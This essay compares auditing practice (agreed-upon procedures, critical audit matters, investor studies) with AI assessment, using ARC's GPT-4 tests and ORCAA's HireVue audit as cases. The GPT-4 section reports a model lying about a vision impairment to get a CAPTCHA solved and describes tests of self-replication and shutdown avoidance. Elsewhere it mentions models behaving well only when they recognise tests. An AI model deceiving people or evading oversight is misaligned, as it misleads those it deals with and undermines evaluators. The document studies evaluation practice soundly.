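Accountants have another kind of report for clients who want facts without a verdict. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the practitioner agree in advance on exactly which procedures the practitioner will perform. The practitioner performs them and reports the results, and readers draw their own conclusions. The IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020) gives examples outside accounting, including watching the destruction of counterfeit goods and checking how a lottery generates its draws.

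The standard defines findings as factual results that anyone can verify objectively, so different practitioners who perform the same procedures should get equivalent results. Findings don't include opinions, conclusions or recommendations. The standard warns against words such as "certify" and "verify", which can imply assurance, and against "material" and "significant", which readers can interpret differently.

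For example, an AI assessor and a developer might agree on 500 harmful requests, the model's settings and a rule for scoring each reply. The assessor reports that the model refused 488 requests and complied with 12, and leaves the reader to decide whether 12 is alarming. Even this simple finding might not fully meet the definition, because an AI model can answer the same request differently each time, so a second assessor might count 9 or 15. The scoring rule would also have to leave little room for argument about what counts as compliance. The parties could handle the variation by agreeing on repeated runs and a range of results, but many questions about AI behaviour have no scoring rule that experts would accept.

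The report must state that the work was not an assurance engagement, that the report offers no opinion, and that further procedures might have revealed other matters. It must state its purpose and warn that it may not suit other purposes. The practitioner may also restrict who can use it. If the report includes a summary, it must state that the summary does not replace the full report.

These terms suit an AI assessor with limited access. A small team can publish useful measurements without claiming to have judged a company, and other experts can repeat the work. Nobody has to decide whether a gap is pervasive, because the report has no overall verdict that the gap could affect.

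A report without a conclusion leaves readers to interpret the findings themselves, often without the expertise or the confidential background. They also have to ask who chose the procedures. The client acknowledges that the procedures suit the purpose, but the practitioner expressly does not vouch for this. The practitioner must refuse work they know to be unsuitable, for example if the client has picked the procedures to bias readers' decisions. The international ethics code for accountants doesn't require independence for this kind of work, though the report must disclose whether any independence requirement applied. A developer could choose 500 requests that its model handles well, and an assessor who didn't realise this could still report the results accurately.

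More fundamentally, an agreed-upon procedures report cannot include the hardest judgement calls. When CAISI first dismissed the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and later changed its mind, it was judging what attackers could do with them. A report limited to verifiable findings could describe the flaws and any attacks the parties had agreed to try, but not the assessor's judgement about what the flaws meant.

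### KPMG grades Rolls-Royce's judgements

The accounting firm KPMG tried to publish judgements about parts of a company's accounts without giving opinions on those parts. KPMG's audit report in Rolls-Royce's *Annual report 2013* was more specific than PwC's report on the same company a decade later.

KPMG gave a clean opinion on Rolls-Royce's accounts and then set out ten findings on difficult matters. In five of them, it called the company's judgements, estimates or presentation "balanced". In a sixth, it found that the estimates for long-term civil aerospace contracts had led to "mildly cautious" profit recognition. A seventh concerned Daimler's right to sell Rolls-Royce its half of a company they owned jointly. Rolls-Royce had to record the estimated price as a liability, and KPMG found the estimate "acceptable but mildly optimistic", so the liability was somewhat lower than it might have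 been. KPMG gave no such grade in the other three findings. In one of these, on the disclosure of bribery investigations, it concluded that it was too early to estimate any fines.

Before the findings, KPMG stated that it did not "express any opinion on these individual risks", because it had designed its procedures for the accounts as a whole. This disclaimer matters in practice because KPMG set materiality for the group at £86 million, or 4.9% of profit before tax. An error of £40 million in the Daimler liability might not affect the opinion on the group's accounts but could matter greatly to someone interested only in that liability. An auditor giving a separate opinion on the liability would need a threshold suited to it and might need more evidence.

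However, "mildly optimistic" is a conclusion about a part. It wouldn't count as a finding in an agreed-upon procedures report, because another competent auditor might have called the same estimate balanced. KPMG's disclaimer limits how much assurance readers should take from the grade, but the grade is still a judgement. It is probably best described as a graded conclusion without its own assurance level, which falls between a finding and a separate opinion.

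The ban on piecemeal opinions did not stop KPMG from giving grades, because its overall opinion was favourable and the grades did not contradict it. If KPMG had disclaimed an opinion on the accounts, five grades of "balanced" would have created the impression the ban is meant to prevent.

The grades had other weaknesses. KPMG attached no amounts to them, so readers could not tell whether the caution on aerospace contracts outweighed the optimism about Daimler. KPMG's report on another company, New World Resources, quoted in a 2016 KPMG leaflet, described an estimate of closure and restoration costs in almost exactly the words KPMG had used for the Daimler liability. Fixed phrases let readers compare companies, but they can also become boilerplate.

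The client also had to agree. Collins and Cates (2014), in *Sharing audit insights*, explained that KPMG had tried published findings in three audit reports and would now offer them to any company that asked before its final audit began. They argued that KPMG needed the company's consent because audit findings are confidential. The deadline was meant to prevent suspicion of bias by making companies decide before they saw their grades. AI assessors could adopt this useful precaution. But managers already know how aggressive their own estimates are, so those expecting poor grades can still decline at the start. In KPMG's survey, 80% of respondents thought that audit reports should include findings.

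### Why sustainability reports don't need key matters

AI assessments may have more in common with checks on companies' environmental and social reporting than with audits of accounts. Those checks cover a broad subject, their methods are still developing, and many examine only part of what a company publishes. The IAASB's new standard for this work, ISSA 5000, applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to RSM. The checks use the same scheme of modified verdicts as audits. The IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) include modified reports, among them a qualified conclusion, an adverse conclusion and a disclaimer, according to Finance Director Europe's *IAASB publishes new ISSA 5000 reports*.

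The IAASB considered requiring key audit matters beyond audits but decided against it, and gave its main reasons in the *Explanatory Memorandum* to its 2023 draft. Respondents to an earlier survey had opposed extending them to other assurance reports. Some feared that the costs would exceed the benefits, or wanted to keep such reports more flexible and distinct from audits. The IAASB added that key audit matters might not suit engagements with a narrow scope, and that even in financial audits they are compulsory only for listed companies.

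The respondents' other concern was that if a limited assurance report also described key matters, readers would think it offered more assurance than it did. Under ISAE 3000, the IAASB's general standard for assurance outside financial accounts, a practitioner can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and state the conclusion positively, for example that a report is accurate. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and typically states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the report is wrong. The sample conclusion for the lowest AI Assurance Level has the same form.

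Comments on the draft strongly supported leaving out the requirement to report key matters. According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2024), respondents thought key matters could confuse readers of limited assurance reports, which must already summarise the work performed. The board kept its decision but plans to reconsider it once practitioners have used the standard for some time. Meanwhile, practitioners may report key matters voluntarily or because a law requires it.

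The concern about false reassurance applies to AI assessments, most of which are narrow and brief. But the IAASB relied on what respondents expected readers to think, and its stated reasons don't include any test of how readers interpret such reports.

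## How readers respond to critical matters

Researchers began testing how people react to critical matters several years before American auditors had to publish them. In experiments, participants read audit reports that are identical except for one passage, so that passage probably explains any large difference in their answers. But the companies are usually invented, and participants lose little if they are wrong. In market studies, researchers look at how share prices moved when real reports came out. Investors have their own money at stake, but the annual report that includes the auditor's passage also contains many other facts that could move the price.

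Most of the experiments find that critical matters influence readers, but most market studies find little or no effect on prices. Minutti-Meza (2021) reviewed both kinds of research in *The art of conversation*. He was disappointed with the disclosures so far but still hoped for better ones.

### Where readers look

Sirois, Bédard and Bera (2018), in *The Informational Value of Key Audit Matters in the Auditor's Report*, tracked the eye movements of accounting students as they read. The researchers varied whether the audit report included no key audit matters, one or three, and whether it outlined the auditor's procedures for each. Students whose report included a key audit matter turned sooner to the company's disclosures on that subject and gave them relatively more attention. When the report included several, students paid less attention to the remaining material.

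An AI assessor that describes several hard judgements could therefore draw readers' attention away from an important finding elsewhere in the report, and perhaps from the verdict itself. *When do investors value key audit matters?* (2021) reports an experiment in which key audit matters drew investors' attention away from the messages considered core to an audit report. The key audit matters also made the audit seem more valuable and credible, but only when the auditor was not one of the four largest firms, whose audits investors rated highly either way. A little-known AI assessor might similarly gain credibility by describing hard calls, even if it had handled them badly.

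Experiments by Kachelmeier, Schmidt and Valentine, described in UT Austin's *New ‘Critical Audit Matters’ Serve as Warning for Investors* (2016), are better evidence of what readers conclude than eye movements are. Practising lawyers, financial analysts and investors saw mock audit reports with and without critical audit matters (CAMs). A CAM lowered readers' confidence in the area it concerned but not in the accounts overall, so they apparently did not take it for a hidden qualification of the whole opinion. Their lower confidence may even have been sensible, because an estimate that is hard to audit is more likely to be wrong.

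The stated reason for the difficulty also affects readers. *Effects of Attribution and Auditors' Response Readability of Critical Audit Matter* (2026) reports an experiment in which non-professional investors read auditors' reports that traced a critical audit matter either to the company's management or to the nature of the accounts. Investors thought most highly of the audit when the report pointed to management and described the auditor's response readably. But when the response was readable, they also lowered their valuation of the company more if the report pointed to management. Similarly, an AI assessor who explains a hard judgement by writing "we could not tell because the company kept poor records" is criticising the company, whereas one who writes "we could not tell because nobody has a reliable test" is not.

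Readers' opinions of the auditor and of the company can also diverge. *The Effects of Disclosing Critical Audit Matters and Auditor Tenure* (Rapley, Robertson and Smith, 2021) found that perceptions of audit quality and of the credibility of management's disclosures moved in opposite directions. A survey that asked only whether readers "trusted the report" could miss both changes.

### When the auditor explains the outcome

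Christensen, Glover and Wolfe (2014) gave audit reports to business school graduates who invest in individual shares. One group received a standard report, another received a report with a critical audit matter (CAM) about the company's fair value estimates, and a third read the same information in management's notes to the accounts. Participants who read the CAM were more likely to change their investment decision than those in either other group, so the information had more influence when it came from the auditor.

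The effect was smaller when the CAM came with a paragraph that offered a resolution of the matter. The paragraph helped if the auditor really had settled the doubt, because investors who sold after reading the CAM alone would have been overreacting. But if much of the doubt remained, the paragraph gave false reassurance. The experiment doesn't show how much investors' decisions should have changed, so it can't settle whether the paragraph helped.

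The case of the German payments company Wirecard shows how badly a stated outcome can mislead. Minutti-Meza describes a key audit matter about a whistleblower's allegations in Singapore, which EY included in its report on the company's 2018 accounts. EY wrote that its procedures "did not lead to any reservations" about the accounting. In June 2020, EY refused to give an opinion on the 2019 accounts because it could not verify almost €2 billion in cash. Investors who want auditors to state their findings would have found one in the 2018 report, and it would have reassured them about a company that was about to collapse.

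KPMG's report on the 2016 accounts of Carillion, a British contractor, included key audit matters on contract revenue and goodwill, and irregularities were later alleged in both areas. KPMG had marked the contract risk as lower than the year before, and Carillion collapsed in January 2018. Minutti-Meza read the expanded reports that preceded Wirecard's failure and scandals at 11 British companies, and thought none would have helped readers recognise poor financial reporting. He chose these companies because they had got into trouble, so his reading can't show how often a key audit matter prompts someone to fix a problem in time.

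Stated conclusions can still help if they distinguish better companies from worse ones. Minutti-Meza cites an experiment by Elliott and colleagues (2020) on company-specific comments by auditors, in which participants placed a higher value on companies with better financial reporting. KPMG tried to provide this kind of information with its grades for Rolls-Royce.

### Blame after a failure

If a company's accounts turn out to be wrong, investors may sue the auditor, and an American jury may have to decide whether the auditor was negligent. Two experiments published in 2016 found opposite effects of critical audit matters (CAMs) on that decision. Minutti-Meza reports that Brasel and colleagues found CAMs made jurors less likely to hold the auditor liable. *The Effects of Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs and Accounting Standard Precision* (Gimbar, Hansen and Ozlanski, 2016) found that CAMs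 could increase the auditor's liability.

According to an earlier version of their paper, Gimbar and colleagues had mock jurors read a case under either precise accounting rules or broad principles. The audit report contained no critical audit matter (CAM), a CAM related to the lawsuit or a CAM about something else. Without a CAM, jurors treated the auditor more leniently under precise rules. Either kind of CAM reduced that leniency, but neither made a difference under broad principles.

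The proposed explanation is that jurors think a precise rule leaves the auditor little choice, so an auditor who follows it seems less responsible for the result. A critical audit matter (CAM) reminds jurors that the auditor used judgement, even if it was about a different part of the accounts. Under broad principles, jurors already know the auditor used judgement, so the CAM adds nothing.

Brasel and colleagues' result may instead reflect forewarning. Readers who know that an estimate was difficult have less reason to feel deceived when it turns out to be wrong. Kachelmeier and colleagues (2020) attributed the conflict between the experiments to measurement uncertainty, which is how far even a careful estimate could be from the truth. Readers can take a CAM on an asset that nobody trades as a warning that its value may be wrong. A CAM on an asset that the auditor could simply have counted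 is a much weaker excuse for an error, and may even suggest that the auditor knew where to look and still missed it.

The results of later experiments also depend on the details. Two experiments reported in *Evidence on how different interventions affect juror assessment* support the prediction that a CAM on the disputed area lowers perceived culpability. Portland State University's *New Study Highlights Practical Implications of ASC 205-40 for Auditors* describes a similar result for CAMs on whether a company could stay in business. Readers blamed the auditor less because they believed the auditor had taken the necessary steps. They could be wrong, because a CAM may describe steps that were not enough.

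In *The Importance of Clarification of Auditors' Responsibilities*, jurors judged auditors more negligent if the report contained a related critical audit matter (CAM). An explanation of "reasonable assurance" reduced this effect by making the auditor seem less in control of the error. The IAASB requires such an explanation, but the PCAOB decided against it. In an earlier version, *The Impact of Proposed Changes to the Content of the Audit Report*, merely identifying a CAM made no significant difference compared with the standard report.

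AI assessors often have to judge things that nobody can measure precisely, such as whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Warning readers about these judgements in advance might therefore protect assessors if a favourable verdict proves wrong. They could lose some of that protection if a law later gave them an exact criterion and they described how much judgement they had needed to apply it.

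These effects also give assessors reasons to report too much. Minutti-Meza notes that auditors might add CAMs to reduce their expected liability. Vinson and colleagues (2019) found that jurors judged an auditor more negligent for removing a CAM than for reporting it, so dropping an old CAM is risky. But jurors were harsher if the auditor had reported the same CAM for several years. An assessor who lists every doubt in self-defence may gain some protection, but readers may pay less attention to the rest of the report.

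### What share prices show

The United Kingdom introduced expanded audit reports in stages. From 2013, the requirement covered companies with a premium listing on the London Stock Exchange, but not those on its Alternative Investment Market (AIM), where most companies are smaller. *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2018) compared both groups over the two years before and after the change.

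Suppose premium share prices typically moved by 2% around the publication of an annual report before the change and by 2.5% afterwards. If the typical movement for AIM shares also rose from 2% to 2.5%, the estimated effect of the new audit reports is zero, because something else probably caused both increases. If it stayed at 2%, the estimated effect is half a percentage point. The researchers found no evidence that the new reports affected the size of price movements or trading volume. Longer audit reports and reports with more risks did not produce stronger reactions either.

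Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson examined price changes over three days around each report. Their sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.19% for each additional risk the auditor disclosed, but they found no significant reaction. They also looked for delayed reactions over periods of up to a year and found none.

American results are similar. Burke and colleagues (2023) compared changes before and after the critical audit matter (CAM) rule. They found that CAMs gave the market no new information on average, but that there were significant changes in the notes to the accounts that CAMs referred to, according to CalCPA's *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters*. In the PCAOB's *Further Evidence on the Initial Impact of Critical Audit Matter Requirements* (2022), about a quarter of the audit partners surveyed reported that a company had changed its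 disclosures because of CAMs. Most said the company had added detail or made minor wording changes. Some of the rule's benefit may therefore reach investors through the company's own disclosures.

*Unintended Effects of Critical Audit Matters* (2024) summarises a study by Klevak, Livnat, Pei and Suslava (2023) that reached a different conclusion. In the first wave of CAMs, from July 2019 to May 2020, companies with more extensive CAMs had more volatile share prices and lower returns, and analysts disagreed more about them. The researchers inferred that the market saw these companies as riskier. If so, some investors may have treated a difficult audit as a sign of a bad company.

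But companies with long CAMs may be more complicated and uncertain, in which case investors had not misread anything. Minutti-Meza points out that comparing companies over such a short period can't support strong causal claims. The period also included the stock market crash at the start of the pandemic. *Are Critical Audit Matters Informative?*, a working paper that also found more negative reactions to longer disclosures, reports that most of the first CAMs appeared in February 2020. Burke and colleagues' comparison is stronger evidence of cause, because measuring changes largely cancels out lasting differences between companies.

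### Why a price may not move

Investors may already have known what the auditor wrote. Lennox and colleagues searched the companies' earlier annual reports, earnings announcements and conference calls, and found that the vast majority of the risks were already public. This is probably the main reason prices did not react for large British companies, which analysts follow closely. But it doesn't fully explain the result, because prices did not react to unexpected risks either.

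It is also possible that few people had read the passages. Of 97 investors who completed the survey in the PCAOB's *Evidence on the Initial Impact of Critical Audit Matter Requirements* (2020), 63% had heard of CAMs but only 31% had seen one. In the PCAOB's 2022 survey of 53 investors, 76% had heard of them and 57% had seen one. Both samples are small. Prices can still move if only a few large investors read the report and trade on it, so low readership is a weaker explanation for a big company than for a small one.

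Investors sometimes neglect useful wording in audit reports. UT Austin's *Investors May Be Missing Hidden Warnings in Audit Reports* (2015) describes an analysis by Czerney, Schmidt and Thompson of more than 30,000 favourable reports on American companies from 2000 to 2009. Companies whose reports contained extra explanatory language were more likely to have to correct their accounts later. The same researchers later found only a slight market reaction to such reports. The lack of a market reaction is therefore weak evidence that the text contains nothing useful.

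An unchanged price could also mean that investors understood the report correctly. If the auditor struggled with an estimate but ended up satisfied, the company need not be worth any less. Minutti-Meza argues that a disclosure should affect a company's value only if it is new, relevant to investors and about a threat that the audit may not have dealt with. By this standard, the price may have stayed the same because investors believed the statement that a CAM doesn't alter the opinion.

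Averages can also hide real effects. If one disclosure in five contains news that lowers a share price by 0.5%, and the other four contain nothing new, the average effect is a fall of 0.1%. That would probably have been too small to detect in Lennox and colleagues' study, even though the news mattered to the shareholders of one company in five.

Investors' statements suggest that they use CAMs in ways that wouldn't show up in prices. More than nine in ten of the 100 institutional investors surveyed by the Center for Audit Quality said that CAMs affect their decisions, according to CFO Brew's *Investors are swayed by critical audit matters, survey finds* (2024). The survey may overstate the effect, since people like to appear diligent and the Center represents accounting firms. Maroun, Duboisée de Ricquebourg and Ecim (2025) interviewed experienced investors in detail for *‘Standard KAMs’,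 ‘Canary KAMs’, and ‘Naughty KAMs’*. These investors don't adjust a price directly for the number or type of key audit matters, but use the matters alongside other information to judge a company's risks. Some investors told the PCAOB that CAMs gave them questions to ask management, and a good answer could leave the price unchanged.

### Whether auditors become more careful

Auditors who know that readers will see a description of their work may take more care over it, or they may feel that warning readers has fulfilled their duty. Minutti-Meza reports that Asbahr and Ruhnke (2019) found evidence for the second effect. Participants in their experiment proposed smaller corrections to an accounting estimate if the report would describe it as a key audit matter. Asbahr and Ruhnke suggest that the disclosure acted as a "moral license" to let the company's figure stand.

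Studies of real audits disagree about whether quality changed. Reid and colleagues (2019) concluded that it improved after the UK's reform, partly because companies showed fewer unexplained accounting adjustments and were less likely to meet or beat analysts' forecasts, which can be a sign of manipulated profits. Gutierrez and colleagues found no improvement in their measure. They also found that Reid and colleagues' result on adjustments depended on the method and years chosen, and they could not reproduce the result on forecasts. Minutti-Meza, a co-author of the Gutierrez study, sides with this more sceptical view. A study of New Zealand by Li and colleagues (2019) found better audits and higher fees, but it had a small sample and no comparison group.

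In the PCAOB's 2020 survey of American audit partners, only 3% of 902 said they had changed their audit procedures because of CAMs. The figure was below 1% for the smaller companies that came under the rule later. Partners are unlikely to admit that they have become less careful, so the survey is better evidence against a large improvement than against moral licensing. Another 19 partners said they had felt pressure to name at least one CAM even though they believed nothing met the definition.

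Disclosure may also change how companies treat their auditors. The European Accounting Association's *The consequences of disclosing key audit matters (KAMs)* reports that the prospect of a key audit matter affects managers' willingness to share information with the auditor, sometimes reducing it. In the PCAOB survey, fewer than 2% of partners said that CAMs had constrained their communication with audit committees, but managers may behave differently from the directors who oversee them. The risk is greater for AI assessors, who depend on developers for access and may get less evidence the year after they publish an awkward critical matter.

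### From investors to readers of AI assessments

None of these experiments used an AI assessment. The results most likely to apply to AI assessments depend on general reading habits. Readers directed to one part of a report pay less attention to the rest, and an explanation from a trusted source can reassure them whether or not reassurance is warranted. The results on jurors are less certain to apply, because AI assessors have no settled professional standards against which a court could judge them.

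The market results are a poor guide to how readers of AI assessments will respond, mainly because investors already knew about most of the risks the auditors reported. An AI assessor often works from confidential evidence, so a critical matter may be the first public sign of a problem. Readers could then react more strongly than investors did, which would make both useful corrections and misunderstandings larger.

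Studies of investors with fewer sources of information offer only weak support for this prediction. *The consequences of expanded audit reports for small and risky companies* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of extending the British requirement to AIM companies in 2017. An earlier version, *Consequences of the expanded audit report for small and high-risk companies*, found only a marginal rise in trading volume, and that result depended heavily on the measure used. In mainland China, one study found a market reaction to the new reports, but another with a larger comparison group did not.

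Trading also protects investors from some of their own mistakes. If many small investors panic over a CAM and sell, a better-informed investor can profit by buying their shares, which pushes the price back up. Nobody makes money this way by correcting a minister or a hospital manager who has misread an AI assessment. The experiments on individual readers are therefore more relevant to AI assessments than the lack of a market reaction.

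Investors can also learn from experience, because they see a report on the same company every year, with a prescribed introduction to the critical audit matters, and can compare it with reports on competitors. Auditors may learn from investors too, as *Tracing investors' minds* (2026) found that auditors adapt their key audit matters to the questions that small investors ask companies online. AI assessment reports have no common format, and a reader who has never seen a critical matter before can't tell whether having three is unusual.

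A standard format wouldn't guarantee that readers used the information in it. Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues (2020) tested whether professional investors used the auditor's materiality threshold when the report disclosed it. In a main experiment with 246 investors and two smaller ones with 91, they found no consistent evidence that investors did so. Even expert readers could similarly disregard an AI Assurance Level printed at the top of a report.

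AI assessors may do better to explain in plain words how close a judgement was. In *The Effects of Key Audit Matters on the Auditor's Report's Communicative Value*, Köhler, Ratzinger-Sakel and Theis (2020) gave investors a passage suggesting that even small changes in key assumptions could force a company to write down its goodwill. An AI assessor could similarly write that the verdict on a model would have changed if the model had recognised twice as many of the tests.

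Researchers could test such wording before assessors adopt it. They could write a fictional assessment with a favourable verdict and randomly vary whether it describes test recognition as a hard judgement and whether it explains the extra experiments. Readers would say whether the verdict has an unstated exception, whether the assessor separately approved the model's behaviour when unobserved, and how much doubt remains. The researchers would decide in advance how much doubt the fictional evidence justifies, so that they could tell whether an explanation had corrected an overreaction or given false reassurance. Christensen, Glover and Wolfe's experiment could not show this.

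## Two limited assessments taken for audits, GPT-4 and HireVue

Two early AI assessments came to be seen as broader than they were as companies and journalists repeated the results, even though the limits of both were in writing from the start. In one, a non-profit tested whether GPT-4 could spread and sustain itself without human help. In the other, a consultancy examined part of HireVue's hiring software for bias.

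### What the Alignment Research Center tested

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and released it the following March. Before the release, OpenAI gave early versions to outside experts, including the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) evaluation team, which later became METR.

ARC examined one danger, that a capable model might try to acquire resources and stop people from switching it off, since resources are useful for almost any goal. It tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and obtain what it needed to keep running. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company's account of the model's risks, lists some of the tasks, including tricking a particular person with a phishing attack, setting up a language model on a new server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

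The model could run code, but ARC had no good way to connect it to the internet. Beth Barnes, who led the team, explained in *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023) that a human acted as its browser, clicking on things and describing pages when the model asked. The testers sometimes chose the best of several actions the model proposed, or corrected facts it had made up, partly because they couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of a task). Fine-tuning might remove a mistake the model kept making, so the testers corrected such mistakes by hand to see whether the model would then succeed.

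GPT-4 still did badly. In a phishing campaign, for example, it would get the steps in the wrong order and rely on a website it hadn't yet built. OpenAI reported that preliminary assessments had found the model "ineffective" at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown in the real world. The same passage describes how the model claimed to have a vision impairment to persuade a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. Someone who remembers only that story would think the overall result was alarming.

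OpenAI also disclosed that ARC had not been able to fine-tune the model and had never had access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems. In a passage that METR later quoted, OpenAI said ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make "a reliable judgment" about these capabilities.

These gaps weaken a reassuring result more than they would have weakened an alarming one, because the final version was more capable and could probably do anything an early version could.

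### How the tests came to be called an audit

In the system card, OpenAI described ARC's work as part of its "expert red teaming", in which specialists try to find a model's dangerous behaviour. Two months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he said that before releasing any new system OpenAI "engages external experts for detailed reviews and independent audits". He did not name ARC, and in the next sentence, about GPT-4, he spoke of evaluations, red teaming and capability tests. But a listener could easily have connected the two sentences. The summary in GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* shortened the first sentence to say that OpenAI "engages external experts for audits".

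METR later acknowledged "some confusion" about whether it was an auditor, without blaming anyone. It said nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, and described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. METR had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. It had worked under a confidentiality agreement and had neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its results would affect release decisions.

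Better access would have solved only the first of these problems. Even if ARC had tested the final model thoroughly and found something alarming, it would have had no right to warn the public and no assurance that OpenAI would delay the release. People who hear that a product has had an "independent audit" probably assume that the auditor could warn the public or delay the release. A scope statement should therefore cover what the assessor tested, whether it could publish its findings, and what role it had in the release decision.

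### What ORCAA examined at HireVue

HireVue sells software that records job interviews and can score the candidates automatically. Some of its scores had depended partly on candidates' facial movements, and in 2019 a privacy group complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission (Kahn, 2021, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*). In spring 2020, HireVue had O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) examine one use of its software. Cathy O'Neil, who wrote a well-known book criticising harmful algorithms, runs the firm.

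ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) concerns fairness and bias in ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The software scored recorded answers and games for eight qualities, such as communication and dependability, and ranked the candidates. The highest-ranked went on to in-person interviews, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest.

ORCAA described its audit as an extended conversation. It read HireVue's documents and asked people how the software could fail. They included HireVue staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA then worked with HireVue to choose the most serious concerns and plan what to do about them.

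One concern was that the software might favour some groups over others. Under the "four-fifths rule", a practical test used in US employment law, each group's pass rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio is 0.93, which is acceptable. If only 55% of women pass, the ratio is 0.73, which may be evidence of discrimination. ORCAA found that HireVue's methods kept its assessments within the legal standard for race, ethnicity, gender and age.

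The audit also led HireVue to find a less obvious difference in how its software treated candidates. The software set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little to analyse. Minority candidates gave more very short answers, so their videos were set aside more often. HireVue closed this gap by having the algorithm score short answers too. That made the treatment more equal, but it doesn't show whether those candidates received fairer scores.

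On the first page of its report, ORCAA wrote that this was "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms". ORCAA had not covered the custom assessments that HireVue builds for individual clients, which might, for example, predict a candidate's future sales. It had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case, so the chosen case was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's word on how far HireVue had carried out the planned improvements.

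ORCAA worded its main finding much more broadly: "The assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It added that it had found no operational risks for clients. It ended by crediting HireVue for volunteering for an audit, which it called evidence that the company cared about fairness.

### HireVue's announcement and the reaction

HireVue (2021) published the results on 12 January 2021. Its press release quoted the main finding but replaced "The" with "[HireVue]", so the sentence began "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised". The release mentioned early-career candidates but called them a "representative use case", which contradicted ORCAA's caution. In *Industry leadership*, posted on the company's blog that day, chief data scientist Lindsey Zuloaga (2021) made the same claim. She also put "HireVue" into the quoted sentence without brackets, so readers couldn't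 tell the quotation had been altered.

Alex Engler, who studied AI policy at the Brookings Institution, accused HireVue of using a partial quotation and misleading phrasing to imply that ORCAA had cleared its assessments generally. He made the accusation in a Fast Company article that Jonathan Low reposted as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* (2021). Engler pointed out that ORCAA had not examined HireVue's most criticised products, which analysed faces or predicted job performance. He couldn't quote ORCAA's report because HireVue let him download it only after he agreed not to share it.

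In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Engler also objected that ORCAA had relied on documents and conversations and had not independently analysed HireVue's data or models. He suggested that under clear professional standards, ORCAA's work might count only as a case study or a review. He preferred an audit of Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, by researchers at Northeastern University. They examined seven models, had access to data and source code, and kept the right to publish their results.

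HireVue replied that it had published the full report and that its press release had specified the scenario. Zuloaga told The Markup (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, 2021) that HireVue had been open to any kind of audit and that ORCAA had asked to study a single use. She said the chosen case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. Engler, however, read ORCAA's report as showing that ORCAA had proposed a broader examination. The report shows that ORCAA wanted a challenging case, which supports part of HireVue's account, but it doesn't show who wanted the audit to be so narrow. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment.

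Her colleague Jacob Appel did comment, in VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. He blamed any problems with the release of the results partly on the lack of legal standards for such audits. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied mischaracterising the audit but agreed that the industry needed a standard definition of an audit.

### Where the limits disappeared

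OpenAI's system card stated the limits of ARC's work clearly, and the confusion came later, when people described outside testing in more general terms. With HireVue, the limits began to drop out in ORCAA's own report. It refers to "the assessments", and only someone who has read the first page would know that this means the ready-made, early-career ones. ORCAA also wrote that HireVue ensured "every assessment" met the legal standard, without repeating which assessments it meant. The table shows how the finding was described from there.

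| Source | What the finding or audit was about | What happened to the limits |
|---|---|---|
| ORCAA | "The assessments" | Stated on the first page, but not in the finding |
| HireVue's press release | "[HireVue] assessments" | Early-career use mentioned, but described as representative |
| Zuloaga's blog post | "The HireVue assessments" | The same, with the alteration hidden |
| Kahn in Fortune | HireVue's "algorithms" | No limit to one kind of assessment |

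Journalists did more than copy the press release. Kahn reported the problem with short answers and ORCAA's concern about accents, and concluded that the audit "mostly gave HireVue good marks". But SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* repeated the main finding as if it applied to HireVue's assessments in general. A year later, HR Brew's *What does an "audit" for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022) reported that HireVue had passed, although ORCAA had set no pass mark. It also quoted ORCAA's warning that the audit was not comprehensive.

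A more thorough audit can be misread too. Christo Wilson, who led the Pymetrics audit, told HR Brew that the company had passed overall, but stressed that he had tested only for bias. He had not tested whether the software chose people who would be good at the job, because he didn't feel qualified to.

### Can a disclaimer survive quotation?

ORCAA's disclaimer was short, plain and on the first page, so clearer wording would probably not have helped much. But because the disclaimer was separate from the finding, a company can quote "work as advertised" accurately and leave the disclaimer out, and readers of the quotation have no reason to suspect anything is missing.

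A limit is harder to remove when it is part of the finding. ARC Evals, as the team was then known, included limits on users, versions and fine-tuning in the conclusion of its own report on GPT-4 and Claude. It concluded that "casual users of these versions" without access to fine-tuning were highly unlikely to be able to come close to the threshold for autonomous replication. The report also warned that fine-tuning by developers could make a model much better at such tasks, even if they intended it for something else.

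ORCAA could also have written: "In the documents we reviewed, HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career candidates met the four-fifths rule." This sentence is less attractive in a press release, but a company could shorten it only by cutting words from the middle or rewriting it. An agreed-upon procedures report would go further by including no conclusion to quote.

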